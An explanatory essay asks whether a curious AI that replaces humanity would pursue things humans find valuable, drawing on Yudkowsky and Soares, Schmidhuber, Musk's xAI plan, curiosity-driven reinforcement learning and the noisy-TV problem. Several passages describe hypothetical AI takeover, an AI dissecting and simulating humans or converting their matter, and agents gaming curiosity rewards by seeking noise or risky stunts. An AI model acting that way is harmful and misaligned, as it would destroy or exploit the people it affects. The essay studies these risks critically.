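# Whether a Curious AI Successor's Interests Would Seem Interesting or Valuable to Humans

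## The question and the argument it tests

People often imagine a monotonous future if AI replaces humanity. A machine with one narrow goal takes control of the Earth, then of everything within reach, and turns it all into copies of a single object, such as paperclips. Everyone dies, and nothing new ever happens again. In a more hopeful version, the machines that replace humans are curious. They explore, invent and discover for as long as the stars last, so the loss of humanity, though terrible, isn't the loss of everything. How consoling this is depends on what the machines would be curious about.

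A *curious successor*, in what follows, is an AI, or a civilization of AIs, that shapes the future after humans and seeks new things for their own sake. Laid out in steps, the hope is:

1. The successor seeks novelty for its own sake.
2. An agent that seeks novelty for its own sake makes a varied and complex world.
3. Humans would call that world rich, meaning that it has much in it that they would, on reflection, find worth attending to.
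4. A rich world is a valuable one.

If all four hold, a future without humans could still be good, or at least much better than one full of paperclips. But a successor could be curious about something that looks uniform to everyone else, in which case step 2 fails. Step 3 fails if it fills the galaxy with things that differ endlessly in ways no human would care about. Even a world that humans would find fascinating could be awful.

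Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the argument at step 1. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they list the idea that AIs would inevitably value novelty and variety among the common arguments for rushing ahead to superintelligence. They reply that any capable agent has reason to investigate things, because information helps it get what it wants, but that it can choose what to investigate by estimating how useful the answer would be. Decision theorists call that quantity the value of information, and an agent can calculate it without enjoying discovery. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants only tasty cheesecake. It spends a million years and a whole galaxy trying every plausible kind, never the same one twice, and an onlooker might well take this for curiosity. Once further improvements become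 negligible, it turns all the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it found.

They think this kind of mind is the most likely outcome, though not certain. But even if step 1 is right, and the successor values novelty for its own sake and keeps exploring after exploration has stopped being useful, part of their objection still applies. They add that if AIs do end up with drives toward finding things out, those drives very likely won't look exactly like human curiosity. (An AI that learned from human writing might be an exception, which is discussed later.) So the successor could be endlessly curious about things that would bore any human.

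### Who has relied on something like it

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since 1990, offers the most developed support for the middle of the argument. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he proposed rewarding an agent each time it finds a shorter way to store everything it has observed, in proportion to the number of bits saved. He argues that science and art are both by-products of this drive, which motivates infants, pure mathematicians, composers, dancers and comedians, and can motivate machines too. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (2010), he describes the agents that researchers had built on this idea as "simple artificial scientists or artists". In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber* episode, he said that "all of science is a history of compression progress." Newton shortened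 the description of falling apples, and Einstein accounted for the deviations that Newton's theory left.

If Schmidhuber is right, the hopeful argument gains considerable support, because whatever the successor did with its time would be the same kind of activity as physics and music. Critics can object that such an agent might get its reward from puzzles made only to be solved, an objection that needs its own section. Even without that objection, the argument has a gap, because Schmidhuber defines interest relative to an observer at a given moment. A pattern is interesting to someone who doesn't know it yet and is able to learn it. So even if the theory is entirely correct, it implies only that the successor would have pursuits that interest it as physics interests physicists. A human physicist might not understand those pursuits, or might understand them and not care.

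Elon Musk made the best-known appeal to machine curiosity. In July 2023 he introduced his AI company, xAI, in a live audio talk on Twitter, and said that the safest AI to build would be one that is "maximally curious and truth-seeking". He thinks that to a superintelligence, "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity", a claim that appears in nearly the same words in Readwise's machine transcript of the talk and in Fortune (2023). He said that the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system are probably less interesting than people, even taken together. He is a great fan of Mars but considers it much less interesting than an Earth with humans on it. Scott Alexander's blog post *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) quotes at length Musk's objections to the alternative of programming morality into an AI. Musk argues that someone has to decide whose morality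 it will be, and that a programmed morality may flip into its opposite.

### Whether humans would interest it, and whether it would interest humans

Musk hopes humanity will survive because he expects a curious AI to find people interesting and keep them around. The subject here is a separate question, whether people would find the AI's own interests interesting. Either could be true without the other. An AI could find humans interesting while its interests offered them nothing, just as entomologists find ants absorbing and ants get nothing out of entomology. A successor could also ignore humans, or exist after they had died out, and still prove theorems that a human mathematician would have badly wanted to read.

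Musk's question still needs an answer before moving on. Alexander's short answer is that scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies usually fare badly as a result. An AI might find suffering more interesting than flourishing, or it might let half of humanity flourish and keep the other half miserable as a control group. Curiosity about a question also ends once the question is answered. Scientists have occasionally raised colonies of very contented rats to see what would happen, he writes, and then went back to experiments that were much worse for the rats. The AI also wouldn't need to keep humanity around to study it. It could dissect a few thousand people, learn the principles and simulate the rest, perhaps as crudely as a city-building game simulates its citizens.

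Yudkowsky and Soares reach the same conclusion by comparing uses of matter. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, they argue that even an AI with something like a drive toward the interesting could always use the matter and energy that make up humans for something it found far more interesting. For almost any set of values, they argue, the most fascinating minds to study wouldn't be human. On Musk's plan in particular, If Anyone Builds It's *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* argues that happy, healthy, free humans are not an efficient way of producing truths. If an AI did settle on something like humans as the most fascinating thing possible, Yudkowsky and Soares expect the result to be horrible for the humans.

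Schmidhuber is far more relaxed about the outcome, but he also expects AIs' interest in humans to fade. In a 2017 interview with The Hindu, *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, he predicted that AIs will be "super interested in us" for as long as they don't understand life and civilization. He added, as reassurance, that in the long run they will care much more about other AIs, just as frogs are interested in other frogs, and will emigrate to space, where the sunlight is.

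All of this is conjecture about machines that nobody has built, and most of it relies on analogy. Still, Musk's comparison looks like the weak point. He compares humans with lifeless rock, but a successor deciding what to do with the solar system would compare them with everything else it could make from the same material. In his favor, a living civilization keeps producing new things, which a colony of contented rats doesn't, so it might hold a curious mind's attention for longer than Alexander allows. That would perhaps delay the loss of interest, but it doesn't answer the point about simulation, because a simulated civilization could also produce new things.

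One of Alexander's examples concerns the other question and is more useful here. He imagines that the most complex and unpredictable thing about humans turns out to be how their fingerprints form, while their food culture is a dull function of a few taste receptors. He asks whether the AI would then grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everybody on sludge. This AI finds humans interesting, as Musk hoped, but what interests it is something they hardly think about.

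More generally, Alexander wouldn't be surprised if most formal definitions of curiosity had a "curiosity-superstimulus", his term for something that scores extremely high by the definition but that people would find very boring. His example is random noise, which counts as more complex than a human being on some definitions from information theory. He concedes that this case is exaggerated, and he offers the general claim as a hunch without going through the definitions. One could check it by taking each definition in turn and looking for something boring that scores extremely high.

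### Three senses of "interesting"

Checking the hopeful argument requires care with the word "interesting", because people use it in at least three senses and the argument can shift between them unnoticed.

Sometimes "interesting" means that a thing holds attention, as gossip and car crashes do. The forum post *maximal curiousity is not useful* points out that people are far more curious about "what Arthur said to Bob about Charlie" than about the number of valence electrons in carbon, the outer electrons that form chemical bonds, although the fact about carbon is vastly more important. Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar example. People were long content to explain lightning as Thor throwing bolts in anger, and the mathematics of the real explanation often bores students today.

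A thing can also *merit attention on reflection*, whether or not it gets any. Carbon and lightning both clearly do. What else qualifies depends on how much reflection we allow. With none, most of modern physics would fail, since most people find it dull and can't follow it. If a person could first become a thousand times cleverer, almost anything might qualify, and the verdict would no longer be recognizably human. A sensible middle is to ask what people would judge worth their attention if someone patient had explained it to them as well as anyone could. This standard settles ordinary cases but leaves some hard ones, such as a theorem whose proof no human could finish reading in a lifetime.

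Finally, what *makes a future better* can differ from what is interesting. Plagues and civil wars deserve historians' attention, but people don't want more of them. *maximal curiousity is not useful* uses this difference to argue against Musk. Judging by their fiction, humans are more curious about conflict than about harmony, so an AI with perfectly human curiosity might leave poverty in place to see what people do at the extremes. Conversely, many good things, such as an ordinary afternoon without pain, don't interest anyone much.

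The hopeful argument requires that the successor's world merit attention, which is what "rich" means in step 3. Step 4 is the inference from there to a better future. Showing that the successor's world would hold human attention is not enough, because a well-designed slot machine can hold attention without meriting it.

### Bits, probability and the shortest program

A *novelty measure* is a rule for scoring how new or interesting something is to a particular agent, given what that agent already knows and expects. For example, a reader of English who sees a "q" in an English sentence expects "u" to come next with about 99% confidence, and learns almost nothing from seeing it. Someone who knows the alphabet but no English might think all 26 letters equally likely, and would learn quite a lot from the same "u".

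The difference can be measured in bits. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, such as whether a fair coin landed heads. A *probability* here is an agent's degree of confidence, between 0 and 1, that something will happen. An event to which the agent gave probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits for that agent. An event with a probability of one in eight carries 3 bits, because 1 must be halved three times to reach one eighth. The "u" carries about 0.01 bits for the English reader and about 4.7 for the other reader.

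Bits also measure how much storage a record takes up, and the two uses are connected because an agent can shrink its record by giving short codes to events it expects and long codes to rare ones. In Schmidhuber's example, a system that has seen many faces can store a prototype and record each new face as a set of small differences from it. A system that had never seen a face would have to store the first one almost in full.

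Taken to its limit, this idea leads to the *shortest program* that reproduces some data. Suppose a camera records the height of a falling apple at 1,000 instants, using 10 bits for each, or 10,000 bits in all. A short computer program containing Newton's law of gravity, the apple's starting height and a few corrections for measurement error can print the same record, and it might take up only a fraction of the space. The length of the shortest such program is the data's *description length*, which mathematicians call Kolmogorov complexity in its ideal form. A million repetitions of "01" have a tiny description length because one line of code can produce them. A million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly have a description length of about a million bits, because there is no pattern to shorten the list and the program has to contain all of it.

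The ideal description length of a set of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. This depends only on the data, apart from a constant set by the choice of programming language. An agent, however, has only the shortest program it has found so far, and, as Schmidhuber notes, no general method exists for finding the shortest one. Two agents with identical records can therefore store them at very different lengths, and a discovery that shortens one agent's program by thousands of bits may not shorten the other's at all.

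## Surprise and random noise

The simplest novelty measure is *surprise*, the number of bits an observation carries for the agent, log₂(1/*p*). An agent that maximizes surprise seeks whatever it predicts worst, and nothing is harder to predict than random noise. The measure still seems a fair first attempt at defining curiosity, because people do pay attention to unexpected events and the agent can compute the score from its own predictions alone.

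Suppose the agent is watching a screen of 1,000 pixels, each of which turns black or white at random with equal probability in every frame. The best possible prediction gives black and white a probability of one half each, so each pixel produces 1 bit of surprise. The pixels are independent, so the total is 1,000 bits a frame.

By comparison, a page of English prose has about 1,800 characters. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated how predictable English is by having people guess a text letter by letter and counting their guesses. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) reports that he arrived at about 1 bit per character, with bounds of 0.6 and 1.3. A page therefore holds roughly 1,800 bits for a good reader, fewer than the 2,000 bits in two frames of static. (At Shannon's upper bound, the page would hold 2,340 bits, which is still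 fewer than three frames.) At 25 frames a second, static delivers as many bits as a 300-page novel in under 22 seconds.

Greater intelligence doesn't stop a surprise-seeking agent from preferring static. A reader who knows only the alphabet gets 4.7 bits from each letter of a novel. Knowing the patterns that run up to eight letters reduces this to about 2.3 bits, and knowing whole phrases and sentences reduces it to about 1. Static gives every viewer 1,000 bits a frame. Because understanding lowers the surprise of everything except noise, a superintelligence that sought surprise would have more reason than any human to prefer static to a novel.

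Such a successor's score would rise with every extra pixel, so its obvious project would be to keep building more sources of randomness and wider sensors to take them in. The result wouldn't have to look like a television, but to a human visitor it would look about as varied as a galaxy of paperclips. Scott Alexander's hunch that most formal definitions of curiosity have a boring "superstimulus" is therefore right about this definition, and the superstimulus is the one he named.

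### What learning can and can't remove

Surprise goes wrong because it adds together two kinds of uncertainty. *Reducible uncertainty* comes from the agent's own ignorance, and more observation removes it. *Irreducible uncertainty* remains however much the agent observes, as with the next toss of a fair coin. (The technical terms are epistemic and aleatoric.)

Two coins show the difference between reducible and irreducible surprise. One is fair, and the other lands heads 90% of the time. An agent that has never seen either coin gives heads a probability of one half for both, so each toss initially surprises it by 1 bit. After a few hundred tosses, it has learned the second coin's bias. Heads now gives only 0.15 bits of surprise and tails gives 3.3, for an average of about 0.47 bits a toss. Learning has removed the reducible 0.53 bits. The fair coin will always give 1 bit a toss. An agent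 that seeks only surprise can't tell the coins apart at the start, and later it prefers the fair one, from which it has nothing to learn.

Which noise is irreducible also depends partly on the observer. An encrypted message is noise to anyone without the key. A process that follows strict laws can look like noise to an agent whose model is too small to capture those laws, or that observes only part of the process. A successor much more capable than humans would presumably find structure in some things that people dismiss as random, and it might be right to spend time on them. But whatever it still couldn't predict would score higher on surprise than everything it understood.

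### Agents with a television

Researchers have known about this problem for decades. They call it the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent starts watching static on a television and never stops. Herrmann and Schmidhuber's *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* still lists it as the standard objection to rewarding prediction error. In 2018, two overlapping teams centered on OpenAI built agents rewarded in this way and observed their behavior.

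In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues gave agents no reward except surprise. Each agent learned to predict a condensed version of what it would see after its next action, and its reward was the size of its error. It never saw the game's score. The agents were tested in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari video games, and the better of the two main versions outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the agent got through several levels, and with a larger training setup it discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. In *Breakout*, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the agent learned to stay alive, because dying would have sent it back to the intact wall, which it could already predict. When curious agents controlled both paddles in *Pong*, the rallies grew so long that the game's emulator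 broke.

This is real evidence for step 2 of the hopeful argument, since agents that sought only surprise learned to play in ways that people recognize as good. But the researchers' explanation limits how widely the result applies. Game designers arrange their games so that each new thing leads the player to the next, so an agent that seeks surprise follows a trail that humans made. A successor exploring the galaxy would have no such trail. Odd measurements in nature sometimes lead to new physics, but nature also produces unlimited random noise.

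The team saw no sign of the noisy-TV problem in the games, so they set out to cause it. They used a simulated maze of nine rooms, in which an agent started in the room farthest from the goal and earned a reward for reaching it. Agents with only that reward never found the goal, while agents that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. They describe the resulting slowdown in learning as drastic, but they show it in a graph rather than giving a single number. Some agents still learned to reach the goal reliably when run for long enough.

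The remote control matters because it let the agent set off noise itself. One of the two versions in the maze counted only errors about things the agent's own actions affect. In principle, this rule should screen out some kinds of noise, such as random flicker in the background, but it doesn't screen out noise that the agent causes. A successor that could build whatever it liked would control nearly every source of noise around it.

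*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tried to get around the problem by no longer asking the agent to predict what would happen next. It took a neural network with random, frozen settings, which turns any screen into an arbitrary list of numbers, and trained a second network to guess that list. The guesses are good for screens like those the agent has seen often and bad for unfamiliar ones, so the error roughly measures unfamiliarity. A given screen always produces the same list, so the agent no longer gets a reward for randomness in what follows a screen.

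They tested it on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which points are so rare that most earlier agents made almost no progress. With the new bonus added to the game's own score, the agent averaged 8,152 points, against 4,753 for an average human. A comparison agent with the older kind of bonus, based on predicting what came next, averaged 400 and ended up stepping back and forth between two rooms. The test version of the game sometimes repeated the player's last move at random, so an agent at the edge of a room couldn't predict whether its next step would take it across. That randomness kept earning the agent its bonus, as a television showing random noise would.

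Once the new agent had collected all the points it knew how to get reliably, it often kept playing beside things that could kill it. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers tentatively suggest that dangerous situations are hard to get into, so they stay rare in the agent's experience and keep looking new. The skull isn't noise, and a person who had finished a game might do the same thing for a while. But a curious agent that has run out of easy progress and spends its time on a few risky stunts isn't making the varied world described in step 2 either.

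### How far newer methods have got

Random network distillation didn't end the problem. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) points out that if the static is part of the picture itself, every frame is new to the second network, so the agent gets stuck much as before. The usual remedy now is to reward improvement in the agent's predictions instead of prediction error. Static should then earn no reward, because watching it never makes it easier to predict. Information gain, a measure designed to ignore noise, rests on the same idea.

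Improvement is hard to measure in practice. Schmidhuber proposed an early measure in 1991, which checks how much the error on an observation falls right after the agent has learned from it. But fitting a model to one frame of static slightly reduces the error on that frame, even though the next frame will be unrelated to it. *Curiosity-Critic* tested this measure on a grid of 30 by 30 cells, half of them learnable and half of them noise. The agent spent only 14.6% of its time in the learnable half early in training and 32.2% late in training, which is worse than it would have done by wandering at random. An agent rewarded for raw prediction error failed completely. The strongest existing method in the comparison reached 52.8% late in training, barely more than the learnable region's share of the grid.

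Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, deal with this by training a second model to estimate how wrong the first one used to be in situations of a given kind. The reward is this estimate minus the first model's present error. With static, the two cancel out on average.

They compared it with six other methods on a standard toy problem, a simulated car in a valley, and measured how much of the range of possible positions and speeds each agent explored. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. The method that rewards only errors about what the agent can affect, which Burda and colleagues had also tried in their maze, covered 91% of the range without noise and 13% with it. The new method's coverage fell from 76.5% to 67%. This was the smallest drop of the seven and the highest coverage under noise, though its lead over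 the runner-up, which covered 61%, is small compared with the variation between the new method's five runs. Without noise, four of the other methods explored more. In the Atari game *Space Invaders*, the method that did best without noise lost its entire score when the researchers added noise, while theirs lost 3.9%.

The newer agents resist noise much better, but they usually perform somewhat worse when there isn't any. Hou and colleagues themselves still call robust exploration around noisy TVs an open problem, and researchers have continued to treat it as one when designing tests. *CIG* (2026), for instance, adds patches of random pixels to its test environments and gives the agent a button that refreshes them.

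How much this matters for a successor is debatable. These are small agents with limited models, and what defeats them in a simulated valley might not trouble a mind that understood what static was. But understanding wouldn't help if the successor valued surprise itself. It could know that the static contained nothing to learn and still want more of it, just as a person can know how a slot machine works and keep pulling the lever. Researchers now treat the pull toward noise as a defect to remove, which makes a successor that seeks raw surprise less likely, at least if its designers intended it to be curious.

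### People and the random pictures

One defense of the successor is that humans may not be so different. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, with 57 people recruited through a Swiss university's website. Each participant saw an image on a screen with three gray disks below it, and clicking a disk led to another image. The hidden map had 61 images, including three goals worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. A short chain of images led to the goals, and two images were traps that sent people back toward the start. The other 50 formed a random region. One disk under the fourth image in the chain led to a random image in this region. From there, two of the disks led to another random image in the region, and the third always led back out.

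The participants had to find a goal five times, and any goal counted. The researchers arranged the map so that in practice everyone kept reaching the same goal, and they randomly chose how much it paid each person. Participants had good reason to keep looking for a better goal if theirs paid 2 francs, but none if it paid 4.

People learned to avoid the traps, but during the first search they spent more and more time in the random region. After finding the goal once, the 2-franc group kept exploring the random region in every later round, and their searches didn't get shorter, although in principle they could have worked out that the region led nowhere. The 4-franc group explored it much less, but some still went in even though they already had the best prize. Participants weren't simply lost, since 30 of the 57 correctly drew the whole path from the traps to the last image before the goals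 when asked to draw the map afterwards.

The team then fitted four computer models to the clicks. One rewarded surprise, one rewarded information gain, one rewarded novelty, meaning the images the person had seen least often, and one had no curiosity reward. The novelty model fitted best by a wide margin, followed by the information-gain model. Novelty and surprise differ when someone knows exactly where a click will lead and wants to go there because they have rarely been there. *Novelty is not surprise*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, reached the same conclusion in an environment without randomness. These results need some caution because the models with a curiosity reward had 27 adjustable parameters each, and the best one predicted just over 40% of individual clicks in the first round and just over 60% in the last, where guessing would get 33%. Modirshanechi and colleagues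 describe the models as ways of summarizing the data and don't claim that the best one shows how people actually think.

So people, like machines, can be drawn to randomness, but the random region in this experiment wasn't visual static. It held 50 distinct images that came up in random order, and the participants chose when to see the next one, which the researchers compare to switching channels or endless scrolling on social media. Participants seem to have been drawn to the images because they were rarely seen. The randomness helped by keeping them rare, and surprise itself explained the clicks less well. The experiment doesn't show whether people would do the same with frames of real static, which all look alike to them, or what people do when no prize is involved. Hou and colleagues took the idea for their method from a 2021 study by Ten and colleagues, which found that people keep track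 of how fast they are learning and favor activities in which they are getting better.

Even if pure noise held people's attention, that wouldn't show that they valued it. In the experiment, the noise competed with other things people wanted, and its pull weakened as the prize they had already found got bigger. After the session, participants could also decide that the clicking had been a waste of time, as people often do after an hour of scrolling. A successor that valued surprise above everything would have no other desire to weigh against the noise and no reason to regret the time it spent on it.

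The question for the hopeful argument is whether static would merit attention on reflection. This test calls for a patient explanation, and the one for static is short. Each pixel in every frame comes up black or white by chance. Someone might still find static soothing for an evening, but it's hard to imagine anyone choosing it when asked what a civilization should do with a galaxy for the next billion years.

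## Information gain and trivial facts

Surprise fails because it pays for noise, so the natural repair is to pay only for what an observation teaches. *Information gain* does this by comparing an agent's beliefs before and after it looks. The agent starts with a question, a list of possible answers and a probability for each. The observation changes some of those probabilities. To find the gain, divide each answer's new probability by its old one, take the base-2 logarithm, and average the results, weighting each answer by its new probability:

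gain = Σ *new* × log₂(*new* / *old*)

Information gain is again measured in bits. It is zero if the observation changes no probabilities, and it can't be negative. Statisticians call it relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Suppose a woman is 90% sure that her keys are in the kitchen drawer and splits the other 10% evenly among eight other places. If she opens the drawer and finds them, she gains log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits of information. If the drawer is empty, each of the other places becomes ten times as likely, and she gains 3.3 bits. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), uses a slightly different definition of information gain, the fall in the agent's uncertainty. By that definition she loses 2.2 bits when the drawer is empty, because she now has less idea where the keys are. Averaged over the two outcomes, both definitions give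 0.47 bits, so an agent that plans by average gain makes the same choices under either.

Information gain handles random noise very well. Suppose an agent wants to learn a coin's bias and starts out thinking every bias equally likely, from never landing heads to always landing heads. The first toss carries 1 bit of surprise but only 0.28 bits of information about the bias. The other 0.72 bits are, on average, irreducible randomness. The second toss adds about 0.20 bits of information, and later tosses add less and less. The total is about 4.4 bits after 1,000 tosses and 9.4 after a million.

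In the long run, the agent's total information gain grows by half a bit each time the number of tosses doubles, because four times as many tosses make its estimate of the bias twice as precise, and doubling the precision adds one bit. The millionth toss gives the agent less than a millionth of a bit, while a surprise-seeker still gets a full bit from each toss of a fair coin. Over a million frames, a screen of 1,000 random pixels gives a surprise-seeker a billion bits, but gives about 9,400 to an agent that is learning only how often each pixel turns black.

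### Agents that seek only knowledge

Laurent Orseau turned this into a theory of agents. He started from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that maximizes reward in a world it doesn't know. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau argued that AIXI isn't fully autonomous because it needs something like a teacher to give it rewards. He proposed an agent with no teacher, whose goal is to explore its whole world in the best possible way. According to *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), a survey with experiments, knowledge-seeking agents differ from the ordinary reward-maximizer only in their utility function, the rule that scores outcomes. An agent that seeks new knowledge for its own sake, as step 1 of the hopeful argument requires, is therefore at least a coherent idea.

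Orseau's early agents sought surprise, which is harmless in a world without chance. Every observation the agent can't predict there reflects its own ignorance, so surprise and information gain are equivalent. In a world with chance, they differ. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, therefore designed an agent that maximizes information gain about which world it is in. They proved that it doesn't treat noise as information, avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps, and learns to predict the consequences of actions it never takes.

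*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, shows the first result on a small grid. A tile beside the starting square produces random observations. The agents that seek surprise stop at the tile and keep watching it. The agent that seeks information gain explores the grid normally, because watching the tile doesn't change its beliefs about which grid it is on.

The proofs concern an ideal agent that weighs every world a computer program could generate, which takes more calculation than any real machine can do, and the demonstration is a toy example. The result about traps, which are situations the agent can't recover from, also offers limited protection. A successor of this kind would have a reason not to burn a library it hadn't read, if its questions covered the books, but no reason to keep the library after reading it.

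Still, this is an improvement on surprise. A mind that sought information gain wouldn't fill the galaxy with static, so Scott Alexander's superstimulus doesn't work on it. The remaining problem is trivial facts, which aren't noise.

### Decks, pebbles and sand

A deck of 52 cards can be in about 8 × 10⁶⁷ different orders. An agent that thinks them all equally likely gains 225.6 bits by turning over every card. To gain as much information about the bias of one coin, it would need around 10¹³⁶ tosses. The order of the cards is a fixed fact, so the agent has learned something it didn't know before, and it would gain another 225.6 bits from each new deck.

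Natural objects, like cards, can provide large amounts of trivial information. A cubic meter of beach sand holds several billion grains. If an agent weighs five billion of them, and each weighing has a thousand possible readings that were equally likely beforehand, it gains about 10 bits per grain, or 50 billion bits in total. By Shannon's estimate for English, a good reader gets that much information from more than 90,000 novels. The agent can then measure each grain's shape and position before moving on to the next cubic meter.

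Scientific discovery scores poorly by comparison when measured by information gain. Suppose that a physicist has a thousand equally plausible laws of gravity and an experiment singles out the true one. She gains about 10 bits about the law, the same as she would from weighing one grain of sand. This somewhat understates what she learns, because the law also answers many other questions, such as where every falling apple will be a second from now. An agent that wanted all of those answers would do its physics early, because that would be the quickest way to get them. But afterward it would still have to learn everything that the laws leave open. The weight of a particular grain follows from the laws of physics only together with a full history of the beach, which would take up far more room than a list of weights. So a successor with a long future might spend a short period on science and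 then a very long one on facts like the weights of grains of sand.

A sensible agent could treat the deck as random, just as it treats the pixels, and ignore it. It has this option because information gain depends on how the agent lists possible worlds, which is a weakness of the measure. The list can contain a single world in which the deck comes out in a random order, or 8 × 10⁶⁷ worlds, each with a definite order. Both lists lead to exactly the same predictions for every card. With the single world, the agent learns nothing about its world by looking at the cards, but with the long list it gains the full 225.6 bits.

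What counts as information therefore depends on the question, which the formula doesn't specify. Even in technical work, the choice of question is open. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) measures information gain about the numerical settings of the agent's model of the world, and notes that this could in principle be extended to the assumptions behind those settings. The noisy television problem can even return if the agent's question is what the screen showed at two minutes past three. One frame of static then provides its full 1,000 bits, because the information gain about an observation itself equals the surprise.

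A designer could keep the agent from studying sand by telling it to care only about laws of nature, or only about questions that people have asked. That might work well, but whether the agent's interests were valuable to humans would then depend on the designer's list of questions, and curiosity would only be the means of answering them. A curious agent with no such list, or with one that arose by accident in training, could reason perfectly and still spend its time studying sand.

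### The digits of pi

Pi raises the same difficulty in mathematics, but only for reasoners with limited computation. Its digits never end or settle into a repeating pattern, yet a one-page program can generate as many of them as anyone wants. An ideal reasoner, which instantly knows everything that follows from what it already knows, is certain of every digit once it has the program, so it gains nothing from the next one. Every real mind, including any successor, is limited. If it hasn't run the program that far, it can only give each of the ten possible digits a probability of one in ten, so it gains log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, from each digit it works out.

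The digits of pi look random as far as anyone has checked. Eurasia Review's *Pi* reports that in April 2026 the mathematician Michael Kleber recorded the point by which every possible string of 13 digits has appeared, about 294.4 trillion places in. Truly random digits would need about 305 trillion places on average, give or take 13 trillion, so pi is within the expected range. Mathematicians suspect that, across all of pi's digits, every finite string appears as often as it would by chance, but nobody has proved it.

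*Pi-high computing achievement* (Guinness World Records, 2026) reports that StorageReview, a publication about data-center hardware, and the memory maker Micron computed a record 314 trillion digits of pi in nearly 110 days on a single server, or about 33 million digits a second. For a mind that wanted to know the digits themselves, that would be 110 million bits a second, more than 4,000 times the rate from the 1,000-pixel static.

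These records are weak evidence that humans find such facts interesting too, because people seem to be drawn mostly by the competition and the machines. Nobody needs the digits for measurement. ScienceAlert, citing NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, says that about 37 decimal places are enough to calculate the circumference of a circle as big as the observable universe to within the size of one hydrogen atom. StorageReview's team told Guinness that they couldn't let a rival's record of 300 trillion digits stand, and Micron drew a lesson about how predictably its storage performs. Tom's Hardware's *Pi calculation world record shattered at 314 trillion digits* explains that computing pi became a way of benchmarking processors. Alexander Yee, who wrote the software behind the recent records, set an earlier one with Shigeru Kondo. He told Plus, a mathematics magazine, that they were both "hardware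 fanatics" who wanted to see how far they could push their own computers.

Some people do take an interest in pi's digits. Yee asks anyone who breaks the record to make the digits available because, as he writes in Numberworld's *Records Set by y-cruncher*, people do actually want to see them. Samora (2026), in *The Afterlife of Pi*, describes William Shanks, an English schoolmaster who in 1853 published pi to 607 decimal places, further than anyone before him. The same essay leads up to a picture that Francisco Javier Aragón Artacho made by using 100 billion digits to steer a walk across a plane. But Shanks wanted to extend the record and Aragón Artacho wanted to make an image, which is different from caring whether the next digit is a 4, and it would be hard to find anyone who wants to read a page from the middle of the 314 trillion.

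By an ideal reasoner's standard, the digits of pi carry no information, but neither does any theorem, since each follows from axioms that the reasoner already has. The limited reasoner's standard isn't much better. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is perhaps the most famous open question in mathematics. An agent that thought it as likely true as false would gain exactly 1 bit by learning the answer, less than a third of what it gets from one more digit of pi. It would gain more from the ideas in a proof, if it had questions about those. But an agent could clearly list true mathematical statements for as long as it could weigh sand.

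### Why some truths don't seem worth having

Philosophers have run into a version of this problem in people. On a view that many of them call veritism, truth is the basic good of intellectual life and the thing that inquiry aims at. Ernest Sosa's best-known case against it is someone on a beach who scoops up a handful of sand and counts the grains. She ends up with a new truth that hardly anyone would think worth having. (Whether a whole life spent counting could be a good one, as John Rawls asked about blades of grass, is a separate question.)

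*Truth and epistemology* (2013), a chapter by McGrath and Fantl, discusses how Sosa tries to avoid the problem of trivial truths. Sosa allows more than one kind of intellectual value, and he judges people's faculties, such as sight and memory, more than their individual beliefs. That explains how someone can be an excellent knower without caring about the first number on page 356 of the phone book. It's less helpful with a successor that counts grains of sand. The successor's eyesight and arithmetic would be superb, but a test of its faculties doesn't cover what it uses them on.

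Alvin Goldman and William Alston limit the aim of inquiry to truths about topics of interest or importance to us. Grimm (2011) replies in *What Is Interesting?* that almost any topic can become important to someone with the right incentive. The 323rd number in the Wichita phone book matters to a person who wants to call it, or to a fact-checker at the phone company. The reply seems right, and a successor makes the problem worse because it is unclear whether "us" includes the successor. If it does, truths about sand count whenever the successor is interested in sand. If it includes only humans, Goldman's rule separates their topics from the successor's without explaining why either set is better.

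Some philosophers accept that every truth is worth a little. Grimm (2008), in *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values*, attributes this view to Jonathan Kvanvig and Michael Lynch, who think people pass over trivial truths because their time is short and other things matter more. Grimm tests the idea by imagining an immortal person, who has unlimited time, and borrowing another of Sosa's examples, 53 motes of dust on a desk. He remarks that if this person would eventually find it worthwhile to count the motes, then immortality is a dreary prospect. His evidence is that counting dust has no appeal at all, even when we think only about our intellectual good.

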